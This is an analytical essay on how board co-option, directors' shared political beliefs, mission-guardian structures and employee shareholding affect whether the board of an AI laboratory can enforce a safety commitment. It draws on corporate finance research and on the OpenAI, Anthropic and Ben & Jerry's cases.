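A hypothetical laboratory has nine directors: the chief executive, one other executive, and seven independent directors. The chief executive was already on the board when she got the job, and the other executive has been there longer. Two of the independent directors joined after she took over. Three of the other five then retire, and three new independent directors replace them.

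| | Before | After three replacements |
|---|---|---|
| Independent directors | 7 of 9 (0.78) | 7 of 9 (0.78) |
| Co-option | 2 of 9 (0.22) | 5 of 9 (0.56) |
| Non-co-opted independence | 5 of 9 (0.56) | 2 of 9 (0.22) |

The number of independent directors did not change, so checking that number alone would miss the shift in control. Before the retirements, the independent directors who predated the chief executive could have outvoted everyone else, but now people who arrived under her hold the majority. If the two newer directors and one older one had retired instead, co-option would have risen only to 3 of 9.

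The measure is crude because it records when a director joined the board, not who chose them. A director whom outside trustees forced on the chief executive still counts as co-opted. At a company that its founder has always run, nearly every other director is co-opted, so the measure cannot distinguish a compliant board from one that challenges the chief executive. It also does not capture whether directors share the chief executive's politics or beliefs.

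### What co-opted boards do

Coles and colleagues studied companies in the S&P 1500, which covers large, medium and small American listed firms, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent, but 47% were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Only about a third were independent directors who predated the chief executive. The share of independent directors hardly changed with the chief executive's time in office, while the co-opted share rose steadily.

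Their most important result for a safety board is that co-option weakens boards' usual tendency to remove a chief executive after the company's shares have done badly. When co-option rose from its average by one standard deviation, or 0.32, that tendency weakened by nearly two-thirds. (The three replacements at the invented laboratory would raise co-option by about the same amount.) On a fully co-opted board, the tendency almost disappeared. The share of independent directors made no significant difference.

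The data on dismissal are rough. Companies seldom admit to firing a chief executive, so Coles and colleagues treated any departure before the age of 60 as forced, which would include somebody who left at 52 for a better job. They also found that when performance is average, higher co-option is associated with more such departures, which does not fit the simple explanation that co-opted boards protect the chief executive. This may be partly because co-option tends to be highest at the end of a chief executive's tenure. The study found that co-opted boards respond less to bad results, but this does not imply that they seldom replace chief executives.

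Chief executives' pay also rose with co-option. It was 7% higher, or about $345,000 a year, for each standard deviation of co-option, and about 22% higher with complete co-option than with none. Their pay was no more closely tied to the share price, so the extra pay does not look like compensation for taking on more risk. Capital spending was about 3% higher for each standard deviation, and 10% higher at companies with fully co-opted boards than at those with no co-opted directors. The differences in capital spending disappeared when the comparison allowed for different trends across industries.

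Independent directors who joined after the chief executive took office looked no better as monitors than other co-opted directors. Where more of the independent directors predated the chief executive, the chief executive's dismissal was more strongly linked to poor returns, and pay and investment were lower. This may explain why research on formal independence has produced mixed results. An early study by Weisbach, summarised by Adams and colleagues, found that boards with mostly outside directors were more likely to replace the chief executive after poor performance. Counting outsiders worked in that study, but it groups directors who hired the chief executive with directors the chief executive may have helped to hire.

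### Which results are about cause

Companies choose their boards, which is a problem for all of these comparisons. A company in trouble may appoint tough outsiders, and in a naive comparison the outsiders would then seem to have caused the trouble. A chief executive who is doing well may get both high pay and friendly directors, without either causing the other.

Coles and colleagues used the 2002 exchange rules to address part of this problem. Companies without a majority of independent directors had to get one, and they generally did so by adding directors. The new directors joined under the sitting chief executive, so a reform meant to make boards more independent also made them more co-opted, for reasons unrelated to each company's performance. Other reforms took effect at the same time, so the researchers estimated the effect of those reforms from companies that already met the rule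 and subtracted it.

The effect on dismissal remained but was only weakly statistically significant. The effect on pay was clearer, but the estimate was nearly four times as large as before, which is hard to believe. The effect on investment was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. So there is decent evidence that co-option itself changes how boards treat chief executives, but much less about how it changes the company's other decisions.

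Research on misconduct is more relevant to safety than research on pay. Zaman, Atawnah and colleagues (2021), in *Fiduciary duty or loyalty?*, compared co-option at American public companies with the penalties those companies received between 2001 and 2015. An increase of one standard deviation in co-option was associated with 4.3% more misconduct, equivalent to about $323,000 in extra fines. The link was stronger for environmental and workplace violations, whose victims are mostly not shareholders. Co-opted directors also attended fewer meetings and proposed fewer agenda items, so co-option may leave a board less informed as well as less willing to challenge the chief executive.

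To test for cause, Zaman and colleagues used cases in which a chief executive died suddenly. A sudden death has nothing to do with the company's conduct, and it leaves directors serving under somebody who did not bring them in. The results agreed with the main finding. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation, although the new chief executive may also behave differently from the old one. The link was strongest where the chief executive had little power by other measures, which is surprising if dominance explains it. The 4.3% effect is small and is not evidence that co-opted boards are reckless.

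Takeover defences make it harder for an outside buyer to gain control of a company and replace its managers. The evidence linking them to co-opted boards is only correlational. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, Miah, Hasan and Mollah report on 5,585 yearly observations of American companies from 2012 to 2022. Companies with co-opted boards had 0.8% more of these defences than others. They also report that a 1% increase in the co-opted share went with a 1.4% increase in an index of defences, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap. The correlation might arise because companies that fear a takeover both want defences and prefer loyal directors.

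A board that means to keep an expensive safety commitment could use takeover defences, which make it harder for investors to buy the company and abandon it. These defences help outsiders only if the directors they protect would stand up to the chief executive.

### When outsiders cannot find out

Even if co-opted directors are weak monitors, replacing them with outsiders may not help. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) studied regulations that forced some companies to add outside directors, so the change did not simply reflect what each company wanted. Performance improved when outsiders joined companies that were easy to learn about, and got worse when they joined companies that were hard to learn about. In an earlier version of the paper, Duchin and colleagues reason that an outsider who understands the business can restrain its managers, but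 one who does not may push it in an unprofitable direction.

An AI laboratory is probably among the companies that outside directors find hard to learn about, because judging whether a model has crossed a safety threshold takes technical knowledge and access to test results that the company's own staff produce. An outsider who owes the chief executive nothing could be willing to stop a release but not know that there was a reason to. However, the study measured how well companies performed, not the harm they did to others, and a board that costs shareholders money by asking for delays might be doing what it promised the public. The result is a better argument for making information easy for outsiders to get than for leaving them off the board.

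Friendly boards have some advantages. *External Networking* notes that powerful chief executives may add people they know because searching for directors is costly, or because they have inside information about who is good. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links co-opted independent directors to more innovation, apparently because managers can take long-term risks without fearing for their jobs. Coles and colleagues found preliminary signs that co-option raised the market value of companies that depend heavily on research and specialised skills, as advanced AI companies do. A chief executive who wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons would also benefit from directors who did not panic when the share price fell. But co-option becomes a problem once the chief executive no longer wants to keep a safety promise.

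### Who runs the mission test

There is direct evidence that companies appoint directors for their views of the company. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2012), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied stock analysts who later joined the boards of companies they had covered, where they counted as independent directors. These analysts had been relatively poor at their work, and 82.0% of their recommendations had been to buy, compared with 56.9% for other analysts. After the appointments, the companies managed their reported earnings more aggressively and performed badly.

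When a laboratory's chief executive screens directors for belief in its mission, the result can still be a deferential board. Suppose 12 candidates for three seats all have long records of worrying about AI, and all pass the screening. In a real conflict, four would defer to the chief executive and eight would vote as they thought right. A chief executive who had worked with all 12 could pick three deferential directors every time, while someone who could not tell the two groups apart and chose at random would do so about once in 55 attempts.

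Outsiders would see the same three impressive careers in either case. The candidates have all said similar things about AI, so Rogoff's suggestion that the public can judge appointees by their past statements and associations does not help much here. It would be more useful to know how each candidate behaved when a boss or a funder wanted something that conflicted with those stated views. A candidate who once gave up a good job over a safety dispute has put safety ahead of career, which papers on catastrophic risk do not show.

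Even a founder who screens directors in good faith will judge whether a candidate "understands the mission" by the founder's own current understanding of it. If the founder has come to believe that safety requires staying ahead of rivals, a candidate who would have held the company to its original promise may now seem naive. The question stays the same, but the acceptable answer changes with the founder's beliefs, and each new appointment brings the board closer to the founder's latest view.

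It would help if someone other than the chief executive both ran the test and decided on renominations. Disclosure could provide a modest further check. The SEC's rule requires a company to name the chief executive as a source of a recommended candidate even if he or she only asked someone else to evaluate that candidate. Most listed companies ignore the rule at least some of the time, and private companies generally don't file this disclosure. For the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic, it therefore matters who proposed each director and who sits on the nominating committee, as well as what the directors believe.

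## What shared beliefs do to oversight and information

Co-option measures when directors joined a board, but not whether they agree with the chief executive. To study agreement, researchers need a belief they can observe for thousands of directors. American election law requires campaigns to report larger donations, generally those above $200, so anyone can look up which party a director has supported. No similar record exists of what directors think about AI, so most large studies of shared beliefs in boardrooms concern political homophily, which is how similar a chief executive's party politics are to the directors'.

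In these studies, boards that share the chief executive's politics seem slower to discipline the executive, but they also seem to learn of trouble earlier. To keep a safety promise, a board needs both information about problems and the willingness to act on it, so shared politics may improve a board's information while weakening its willingness to act.

### Measuring agreement from donations

The usual index comes from Lee, Lee and Nagarajan (2014), in *Birds of a feather*, and Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity Breeds Trust*, later adopted it. Each person first gets a score

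Rep = (R − D)/(R + D)

where R and D are the amounts the person gave to Republicans and Democrats in the last election cycle. The score runs from −1 for someone who gave only to Democrats to 1 for someone who gave only to Republicans. The company's alignment is then

alignment = 1 − |Rep of the chief executive − average Rep of the independent directors| / 2.

A chief executive who gave $9,000 to Republicans and $1,000 to Democrats scores 0.8. If the independent directors average −0.2, the gap is 1.0 and alignment is 0.5. Alignment averaged 0.80 in Dasgupta and colleagues' data, rising from 0.72 in 2000 to 0.85 in 2019.

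Averaging directors' political scores can overstate how closely a chief executive's politics match the board's. Four directors who gave only to Republicans and four who gave only to Democrats average zero, the same score as a chief executive who split donations evenly. That chief executive would get a perfect alignment score of 1, although nobody else on the board shares those politics.

Party donations also reveal little about directors' views on AI. Two directors may both give to Democrats while one wants to pause the development of advanced models and the other wants to speed it up. Still, a donation costs money, and Lee and colleagues present evidence that directors' donations reflect their beliefs rather than attempts to buy political favours. A prospective director can tell a laboratory's founder that he or she worries about AI without spending anything, so the statement is probably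 weaker evidence of belief.

### Weaker discipline

Lee and colleagues studied 2,695 American companies from 1996 to 2009. Where the chief executive and the independent directors were politically closer, boards were less likely to dismiss a chief executive who performed poorly, and the chief executive's pay depended less on results. These companies were also less profitable and more likely to commit accounting fraud, and investors valued them less highly.

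According to The Conference Board's *When the Board Agrees with the CEO's Politics, Oversight Suffers* (2014), a small increase in political alignment between the board and the chief executive raised the marginal probability of high-profile fraud by 3%. Such fraud is rare, so nearly all companies with aligned boards would still not commit it. The effects were strongest on small boards that dealt with the chief executive often, which is a warning for an AI company with six directors who speak to the founder every week.

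Lee and colleagues found that neither other kinds of similarity and diversity on the board nor the local supply of directors explained the results. But a dominant chief executive might both bring in political allies and resist dismissal for reasons unrelated to shared politics. Some of the apparent effect of shared politics may therefore be due to the chief executive having helped choose the board.

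### Earlier bad news

A chief executive who hides a failing project can let the losses grow until they come out all at once and the share price crashes. Dasgupta and colleagues reasoned that if shared politics makes chief executives more open with their directors, companies where the two are politically aligned should be less prone to such crashes. They tested this on 26,228 yearly observations of American listed companies up to 2019, with an average of 7.6 independent directors each.

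Dasgupta and colleagues measured crash risk in two ways. The first measures how far a company's daily returns are skewed towards large falls, and the second compares the size of price swings on bad days with those on good days. When alignment rose by one standard deviation, or 0.21, crash risk the following year fell by 2.3% of a standard deviation on the first measure and 2.5% on the second. These effects are very small, but the researchers put more weight on their direction than their size, because bad news that needs action may be rare but very costly if the board never hears it.

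Nobody observed the conversations between chief executives and directors, so the researchers looked for indirect evidence of them. Independent directors usually earn less than chief executives on large trades in their own company's shares, presumably because they know less. This gap was smaller at aligned companies, although the difference was statistically significant over only some of the periods tested. Aligned companies were also more likely to sell, within three years, acquisitions that investors had disliked from the start. Among companies whose market value had fallen low relative to the value in their accounts, those with greater alignment tended to record larger write-downs, which are reductions in the stated value of assets that have lost value.

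The share-dealing result is the closest thing to direct evidence that directors knew more, but it shows them making money from the knowledge rather than using it to restrain anyone. The sales and write-downs are better evidence that someone acted on bad news.

Aligned companies did not borrow less or have less volatile shares, so general caution does not seem to explain their lower crash risk. Similarity in gender, age, race, industry experience or home county had no significant effect once the researchers accounted for politics. Shared political beliefs may create a kind of trust that those other similarities do not. A shared conviction about AI could plausibly create the same kind of trust, especially among people who have spent years in the same small field, but that cannot be tested with these data.

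### A television network as a natural experiment

As with co-option, companies choose their own boards, so a simple comparison cannot establish cause. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore looked for an influence on directors' politics that companies had not chosen. They used the acquisitions of Sinclair Broadcast Group, the largest operator of local television stations in the United States, whose news has a conservative slant. Sinclair made 163 acquisitions in 96 local television markets between 1984 and 2018.

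The researchers estimated how much directors' donations moved after Sinclair bought a station where they lived, and used that estimate to predict each director's politics. They then calculated each company's alignment from those predictions. Higher predicted alignment went with lower crash risk, and the effect was about as large as in the simple comparison.

Sinclair's arrival moved directors' scores towards the Republicans by 0.023 on the scale from −1 to 1, and had no clear effect on chief executives. Even if all of a company's independent directors lived in affected areas, its alignment would typically change by only about 0.01. The predicted index also seems to use the chief executive's actual donations, so much of its variation could come from the chief executive's partisanship rather than from television. The experiment makes a causal effect more believable, but these problems weaken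 the evidence it provides.

### Why a tough board may hear less

An older model, from *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira 2005; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2007), explains why chief executives might confide in some boards and not others. Directors need information both to advise the chief executive and to monitor him or her, and in the model the chief executive controls much of that information.

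In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The company then faces an unusual decision, and the chief executive learns something important about the options. If the board doesn't learn it too, the chief executive chooses whether to share it. The board next decides how hard to monitor. If monitoring succeeds, the board makes the decision itself; otherwise, the chief executive makes it with the board's advice.

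The chief executive likes good advice but dislikes losing control, and wants a somewhat different project from the one that is best for shareholders. Telling the board improves its advice. It also makes the board monitor harder, because a board that understands the options gains more by taking over. In simplified notation, the chief executive tells the board if

A ≥ p(I) × B

where A is the value to the chief executive of better advice and B is the net cost to him or her of losing control. I is the board's independence, from 0 to 1, and p(I) is how much likelier the board is to take over once it knows. The more independent the board, the larger p(I) becomes.

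Suppose, for illustration, that A = 3, B = 10 and p(I) = 0.4 × I. The chief executive then speaks as long as 3 is at least 4 × I, or up to an independence of 0.75. Above that level, the chief executive tells the board nothing.

Independence in this model means readiness to act against the chief executive, which is close to the willingness to stop a release that a safety board needs. We can therefore treat I as the chance that an informed board would block a dangerous model, and ask how often the board would both know of the danger and block it.

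| Board's chance of finding out by itself | Friendlier board (I = 0.75) | Fully independent board (I = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.90 |

The friendlier board always has the information it needs because the chief executive shares it. The independent board does better only if it has other ways to get that information. Adams and Ferreira similarly conclude that when a board depends heavily enough on the chief executive for information, shareholders never choose one so independent that the chief executive withholds it.

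At the laboratory with the dangerous model, a chief executive who expects the board to refuse the release gains little from its advice and could lose a great deal of control. He or she might tell the board that the tests were too strict and leave out the raw results. Giving directors their own access to the people who ran the tests would inform them better than asking the chief executive to be frank.

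Adams and Ferreira assume that a board cannot simply punish a chief executive for staying silent, because part-time directors may not know what information they need. A written safety threshold partly removes this problem. Directors who know that the company promised not to release a model that scores above a certain level can demand the score and treat a missing one as a breach. They would still depend on the chief executive to tell them about dangers that the written threshold doesn't cover.

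The model also covers countries where one board advises management and a separate board supervises it. A chief executive there can ask for advice without giving information to the people who might overrule him or her, so greater board independence does not discourage sharing information in the same way. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can partly separate the two roles within a single board.

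Adams (2009) used a large survey of directors to examine whether their role as advisers encourages the exchange of information. According to Dasgupta and colleagues' summary, independent directors who monitor more intensively get less strategic information from management. The survey cannot show which causes the other, since directors might monitor harder because managers tell them little.

### When a friendly board helps

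A chief executive with a friendly board could still withhold bad news, since a board that forgives an early confession may also forgive a later disaster. Dasgupta and colleagues argue that openness also requires pressure from outside the board.

In their account, the chief executive learns that a project is likely to fail. A hostile board would dismiss anyone who admitted this, so the chief executive says nothing and hopes the project succeeds anyway. With a friendly board, admitting the problem is safe, and the chief executive will do so if shareholders would force a dismissal after a large loss. If shareholders are too weak to do that, staying silent is also safe, and the chief executive has little reason to speak.

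The researchers measured outside pressure by the share of stock that institutions such as pension funds held, and by an index of provisions that protect managers from shareholders. The results fit their account fairly well.

| What changes as political alignment rises | Strong outside pressure | Weak outside pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of a share-price crash | Falls | No clear change |
| Link between poor returns and replacing the chief executive | No clear change | Weakens |
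| Company's market value relative to its assets | No clear change | Falls |

The harm that Lee and colleagues found thus appears mainly at companies under weak outside pressure, and the benefit at companies under strong pressure. Shared beliefs can make a board better informed but less willing to act, and that reluctance matters more when outsiders apply little pressure.

The outside pressure in these studies comes from investors, which is a problem for safety promises because investors may profit from a release that puts strangers at risk. An AI company can therefore have demanding shareholders and still be in the right-hand column on safety. A founder with a majority of the votes faces even less pressure from investors.

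The kind of bad news also differs. Selling a failed acquisition limits the company's losses and can save the chief executive's job. Reporting that a model has crossed a safety threshold may lead to a six-month delay that the chief executive does not want. It is therefore unsafe to infer that a chief executive would tell a politically friendly board about a failed safety test as readily as about a bad investment.

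Even if the board gets better information, that information may not reach the public. Lee and colleagues found more accounting fraud at aligned companies, and such fraud deceives people outside the company. Directors at an aligned company could therefore know more than directors elsewhere, even as its customers and regulators know less.

### How boards sort themselves

A board can become like-minded without ideological screening, because directors who disagree may leave. In *Director departure following political ideology (in)congruence with an incoming CEO*, Busenbark, Bundy and Chin (2023) studied how directors responded to a new chief executive. Their data covered 203 listed companies that changed chief executive between 2008 and 2012, according to the Strategic Management Society.

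Directors tended to leave when a new chief executive's politics opposed their own and to stay when they shared the same politics. Opposing politics seemed to influence their decisions more than shared politics did, although Busenbark and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. Directors who had previously spent more time with the new chief executive were less likely to leave over politics.

Few of the chief executives and directors in the study held extreme political views. Fortune (2023) reports that the chief executives were moderately conservative, that the directors were somewhat more polarised, and that even slight differences could cause friction. The data end before chief executives commonly took public positions on political issues, so the pattern may be stronger now.

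Suppose the laboratory's cautious chief executive retires and the board hires someone who wants to move faster. Two of the directors who cared most about the safety promise find meetings unpleasant and resign within a year. Nobody removed them, and the company can truthfully say it never screened anyone. But the new chief executive can now influence who fills both seats. Staggered terms and protection against removal would not have helped, because neither stops directors from resigning.

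Executive teams sort themselves in a similar way. *The Political Polarization of Corporate America* (Fos, Kempf and Tsoutsoura, 2022) used voter registrations to follow the top executives of S&P 1500 companies from 2008 to 2020. Teams became more partisan, partly because executives increasingly worked with others of their own party. Executives whose party differed from their team's majority were more likely to leave. Share prices fell when companies announced these departures, apparently because investors thought the companies were losing something useful.

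People who stay may also change their minds. Hudson (2025) studied 823 American companies over 21 years and found only weak evidence that companies selected executives for shared politics, but found that executives gradually moved towards their chief executive's views over the years they worked together. Directors meet the chief executive far less often than executives do, so their views may change more slowly. Still, a director's record of worrying about AI is evidence of what that person believed before joining, and it becomes weaker evidence of their current views with each year on the board.

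### Discussion among people who agree

Like-minded people can also become more extreme by talking to one another, which psychologists call group polarisation. In a group that already leans one way, most of the arguments members hear support that view. Members who want the others' approval have another reason to move in that direction.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, tested this with 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and groups from mostly conservative Colorado Springs met separately to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterward, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. The experiment was small and, unlike directors, its participants had no duty to anyone and nothing to lose if they were wrong.

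Company directors do have such duties, but there are reasons to expect something similar from them. In *Group polarization on corporate boards*, Zhu (2013) examined the premium over the market price that companies pay to buy others. Zhu theorises that directors whose experience inclines them towards a high premium before a meeting will support an even higher one afterwards. *Group Polarization in Board Decisions About CEO Compensation* applies the same reasoning to pay.

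For a safety board, the effect depends on the directors' initial views. If all five directors of the laboratory lean slightly against releasing the model, discussion may make them firmer, which makes the promise more secure. They may also become too strict and block models whose benefits clearly exceed the danger. If the same five directors start out thinking that a careless rival is the greater threat, discussion may make them more confident about the release, even though they would all still describe themselves as worried about AI.

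Discussion does not always polarise a group. The political scientist James Fishkin runs deliberations in which participants receive briefing materials and discuss the evidence. In one, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40% (Colorado Politics, 2026). Sunstein (2000) had already noted that Fishkin's groups do not systematically polarise, and attributed this to the setting, in which organisers present claims of fact and value on each issue.

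A board that had deliberately chosen safety-minded directors could adopt this method at little expense. Before voting on a release, it could ask someone outside the company to write the best case against the decision most directors favour. The chief executive should probably not choose the writer.

### Boards with mixed views

Kim, Pantzalis and Park (2013), in *Corporate boards' political ideology diversity and firm performance*, used donations to measure the political distance among outside directors, inside directors and the chief executive. They conclude that outside directors monitor management better when their political views differ from management's. Companies with politically diverse boards tended to perform better and have lower agency costs, the losses that arise when managers serve themselves rather than shareholders.

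However, Hoang, Ngo and Zhang (2025), in *Polarized corporate boards*, found that politically polarised boards were less likely to force out the chief executive after poor results. The effect was stronger in presidential election years. Directors whose politics were far from those of the rest of the board were also more likely to leave, so these boards became more politically uniform over time.

The two findings may be consistent, because ideological distance between directors and management is different from ideological distance among the directors. Suppose a board has nine members, including the chief executive. Eight directors who differ from the chief executive but agree with each other can easily find the five votes to block a release. Two hostile camps of four may not, since a chief executive who keeps either camp loyal has a majority. National politics also became more bitter between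 the two studies, which might have made the same differences harder to work with.

This offers some support for screening directors on a single narrow point. A laboratory could look for people who all take its safety promise seriously but differ in politics, profession and opinion of the chief executive. They would have enough in common to form a majority and might still catch each other's mistakes. Nobody has tested such a board, and it might still receive less information because it is independent of the chief executive.

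Whether American boards are becoming more alike politically depends on what researchers measure. Hudson and Morgan (2022), in *Ideological homophily in board composition and interlock networks*, followed 408 large companies from 2000 to 2020 and found that directors on the same board had become less alike politically. Dasgupta and colleagues found that chief executives and their boards had moved closer together over nearly the same period. Both can be true, because the average director can move towards the chief executive while directors move further apart from one another.

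Hudson and Morgan also report that liberal boards are more uniform than conservative ones, but this result comes partly from how they measure uniformity. They divide the spread of directors' liberalism scores, which run from 0 to 1, by the board's average score. A liberal board with an average of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2 therefore gets a relative spread of 0.25, while a conservative board with an average of 0.2 and the same spread gets 1. The liberal board looks four times as uniform, although its members disagree just as much. A separate result, that liberal boards more often share directors with politically similar boards, does not have this flaw.

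Hudson and Morgan cannot tell whether boards chose similar people on purpose or just appointed people they knew, because the data do not record who nominated each director.

### Agreeing with the chief executive or with the mission

The political studies mostly compare directors' views with the chief executive's, while a company that screens for belief in its mission compares them with the mission. Directors loyal to the chief executive can be hard to tell apart from directors committed to the safety promise for years. As long as the chief executive is cautious, both seem friendly, and the chief executive has little reason to hide anything from either.

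| Director's commitment | While the chief executive is cautious | After the chief executive comes to favour release |
|---|---|---|
| To the chief executive | Hears bad news and supports caution | Still hears bad news but votes for release |
| To the safety promise | Hears bad news and supports caution | Would vote to stop, but may no longer hear |

If Adams and Ferreira are right, a committed director becomes a tough monitor when the chief executive abandons their shared goal, and the chief executive may then start withholding information. The director may not notice, because reports will keep arriving in the same format from someone who has been candid for years, and a director who still believes they share a goal has little reason to ask for more. OpenAI's former directors have described something similar, saying that Altman kept important matters from them before they dismissed him.

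Directors who want to be able to enforce a promise against a chief executive therefore need to get independent access to the test results while the two sides still agree. A cautious chief executive will readily grant it, but one who already wants to release the model will realize that the directors could use the results to enforce the promise.

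## Directors who guard a mission against investors

Directors who have the test results and want to act on them can still lose to the company's owners. Some companies therefore appoint mission guardians, people whom investors did not choose and who have the power to put a social mission above investors' wishes. Guardians may give in to commercial pressure and do too little, or use their power so badly that they damage both the company and the mission.

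### Why shareholders who care still sell

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call a company's gradual loss of social purpose amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes their explanation. In their account, shareholders care about the harm a company causes, but only as far as they feel responsible for it. When a bidder who plans to raise profits by making the company "dirty" offers a premium for their shares, each shareholder weighs the price against the social damage and the chance that their own decision will determine the outcome. In a large listed company that chance is tiny, so even shareholders who would rather keep the company clean sell.

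Suppose the laboratory with the dangerous model is publicly traded at $100 a share, and a bidder who plans to release the model offers $110. Someone with ten shares gains $100 by selling. She would pay $5,000 to avoid being the person whose sale decides the takeover, but the chance of that is one in 100,000, so avoiding that risk is worth only five cents to her. If everyone reasons this way, the bidder wins, even though each shareholder would have refused if the choice had been theirs alone.

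Directors who want to keep control can drop the costly promise themselves before any bid, which raises profits and leaves a bidder nothing to offer. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe the law obliges them to maximise shareholder value, and this belief leads them to drop the promise even when no bidder is in sight. Directors of a public benefit corporation cannot justify dropping it on those grounds.

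Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder who fears the company will drift from its mission could write the mission into the charter, issue shares with unequal votes, or set up a board like a charitable foundation's. All of these take power from ordinary shareholders.

### Staff and partners who own shares

The *Harvard Law Review* chapter argues that AI companies have defended themselves against the wrong people. When it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were both private, so a bidder could not gain control by buying shares from many scattered shareholders. But both companies had given valuable stakes to employees and technology suppliers, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". Any shareholder who dislikes a board's decision can vote against the directors or sell, but an engineer who owns shares can also leave for a rival, and a supplier can withhold computing power. Altman once told an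 interviewer that losing Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyse OpenAI's work.

Young companies pay in shares because they need scarce people and expensive computing long before they have the cash. In February 2024, OpenAI's employees could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier, so their holdings had nearly tripled in value. Employees with shares like these gain far more from a risky success than those on a plain salary, who tend to want a stable employer.

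The chapter's main example is November 2023, when OpenAI's staff and Microsoft helped reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. Its explanation of their motives is, by its own account, speculative. Employees may have trusted Altman or thought the board had behaved badly, and might have revolted even if they had owned no shares. The episode is good evidence that staff can defeat a board that has no shareholders to please, but weaker evidence that their shares were the reason. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, so Hart and Zingales's original worry now applies to it too.

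Choosing more committed directors does not change what the staff own, so the chapter looks at changing how companies pay them. A laboratory could grant shares that employees receive, typically after three years, only if the company has met its safety goals and avoided accidents. But somebody has to measure safety, and a board that had itself become less committed to the mission could lower the standard. Some dangers would also take much longer than three years to appear.

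Another proposal is a bond that the company does not have to repay if it keeps its social promise. In the earlier release example, selling the dangerous model would earn $1 billion. If breaking the promise also meant repaying a $1.2 billion bond, the release would lose $200 million, and even directors who cared only about money would vote against it. This would make the promise believable without ideological screening. But the lender loses $1.2 billion whenever the company keeps its promise, and according to the chapter, little capital is available on such terms.

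### Measuring drift in hospitals

Mission drift is easier to predict than to measure, but researchers can test for it by comparing American hospitals before and after they convert to for-profit status. Joynt, Orav and Jha (2014), in *Association Between Hospital Conversions to For-Profit Status and Clinical and Economic Outcomes*, matched 237 hospitals that converted between 2003 and 2010 with 631 similar hospitals that did not. They examined the two years before and the two years after each conversion.

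Profit margins rose by 2.2 percentage points at the converted hospitals and by 0.4 points at the others. Death rates among the converted hospitals' patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, did not worsen relative to the comparison group. The converted hospitals also did not cut the share of their patients on Medicaid, the programme for people with low incomes. If they had raised profits by neglecting their mission, one would expect more deaths or fewer poor patients.

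This is evidence against the idea that mission drift always follows investment. But drift is gradual, so two years may be too short to detect it. Insurers, regulators and patients also monitor hospitals, whereas an AI laboratory could relax its safety tests with far fewer people noticing.

### Agents without principals

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but think the danger that they do too much has received too little attention. They call guardians who choose their own successors "agents without principals", because nobody can replace them or pay them by results. They warn of "double trouble", in which such guardians may spend investors' money on a cause and also set the cause back.

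The paper identifies only three companies where guardians could override investors and the mission clashed sharply with profit from the start: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Investors at Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had no agreed way to remove the guardians, whereas a supermajority of Anthropic's stockholders can end its trustees' authority. Most of the paper's case therefore rests on Ben & Jerry's. Fried has also been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which is a reason to check the paper's judgments against other accounts.

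### The bargain of 2000

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978. They sold shares to the public in 1984 but kept control through a class of shares with extra votes. By 1999 the share price had fallen by nearly half from its peak, and in 2000 the consumer-goods group Unilever bought the company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to share power with a board it could not control.

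| Matter | Who had charge of it |
|---|---|
| Finance, operations and choosing the chief executive | Unilever |
| The social mission | The board, working with the chief executive |
| The integrity of the brand | The board, which could block uses of the trademark that it reasonably thought inconsistent with the brand |
| Charitable giving | The board |

Unilever owned every share in Ben & Jerry's but filled only two of the board's eleven seats. The other nine went to independent directors who elected one another, and only a majority of those nine could ask for a colleague's removal.

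The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, including sustainability, support for cooperatives and opposition to a growth hormone given to dairy cows. The mission could evolve, but only in ways consistent with the company's "historical social mission", which the charter described as progressive and nonpartisan. That wording was open to dispute. The independent directors also had no staff of their own, because every employee reported, directly or indirectly, to a chief executive whom Unilever had appointed.

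For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. According to a lawsuit the board itself filed in 2022, it objected that the closure would devastate the local economy, and Unilever kept the factory open. If that account is right, the board succeeded in guarding the mission, since the owner gave up a saving it wanted. Fried and Reiter also report frequent tension in these years and say that the independent directors sometimes considered suing.

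### The licence decision

Activists had been pressing the board since about 2014 to stop sales in the Israeli-occupied territories. Anuradha Mittal, who ran a nonprofit research institute, became chair in 2018, and in July 2020 the board told management to plan a withdrawal. Israeli law bars companies from refusing customers because of where they are, so the Israeli licensee, Avi Zinger, could not lawfully stop selling in the territories while still selling in Israel.

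On 19 July 2021, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also promised that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board had the authority to decide not to renew the licence but did not control the website that carried the announcement, and the chief executive added that promise against the board's wishes. The board told NBC News that the statement did not reflect its position.

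More than thirty American states had laws against dealing with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six of them ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. Zinger, who needed the company's consent to carry on his business, sued. In June 2022, six months before his licence would have expired, Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business and permanent rights to make and sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

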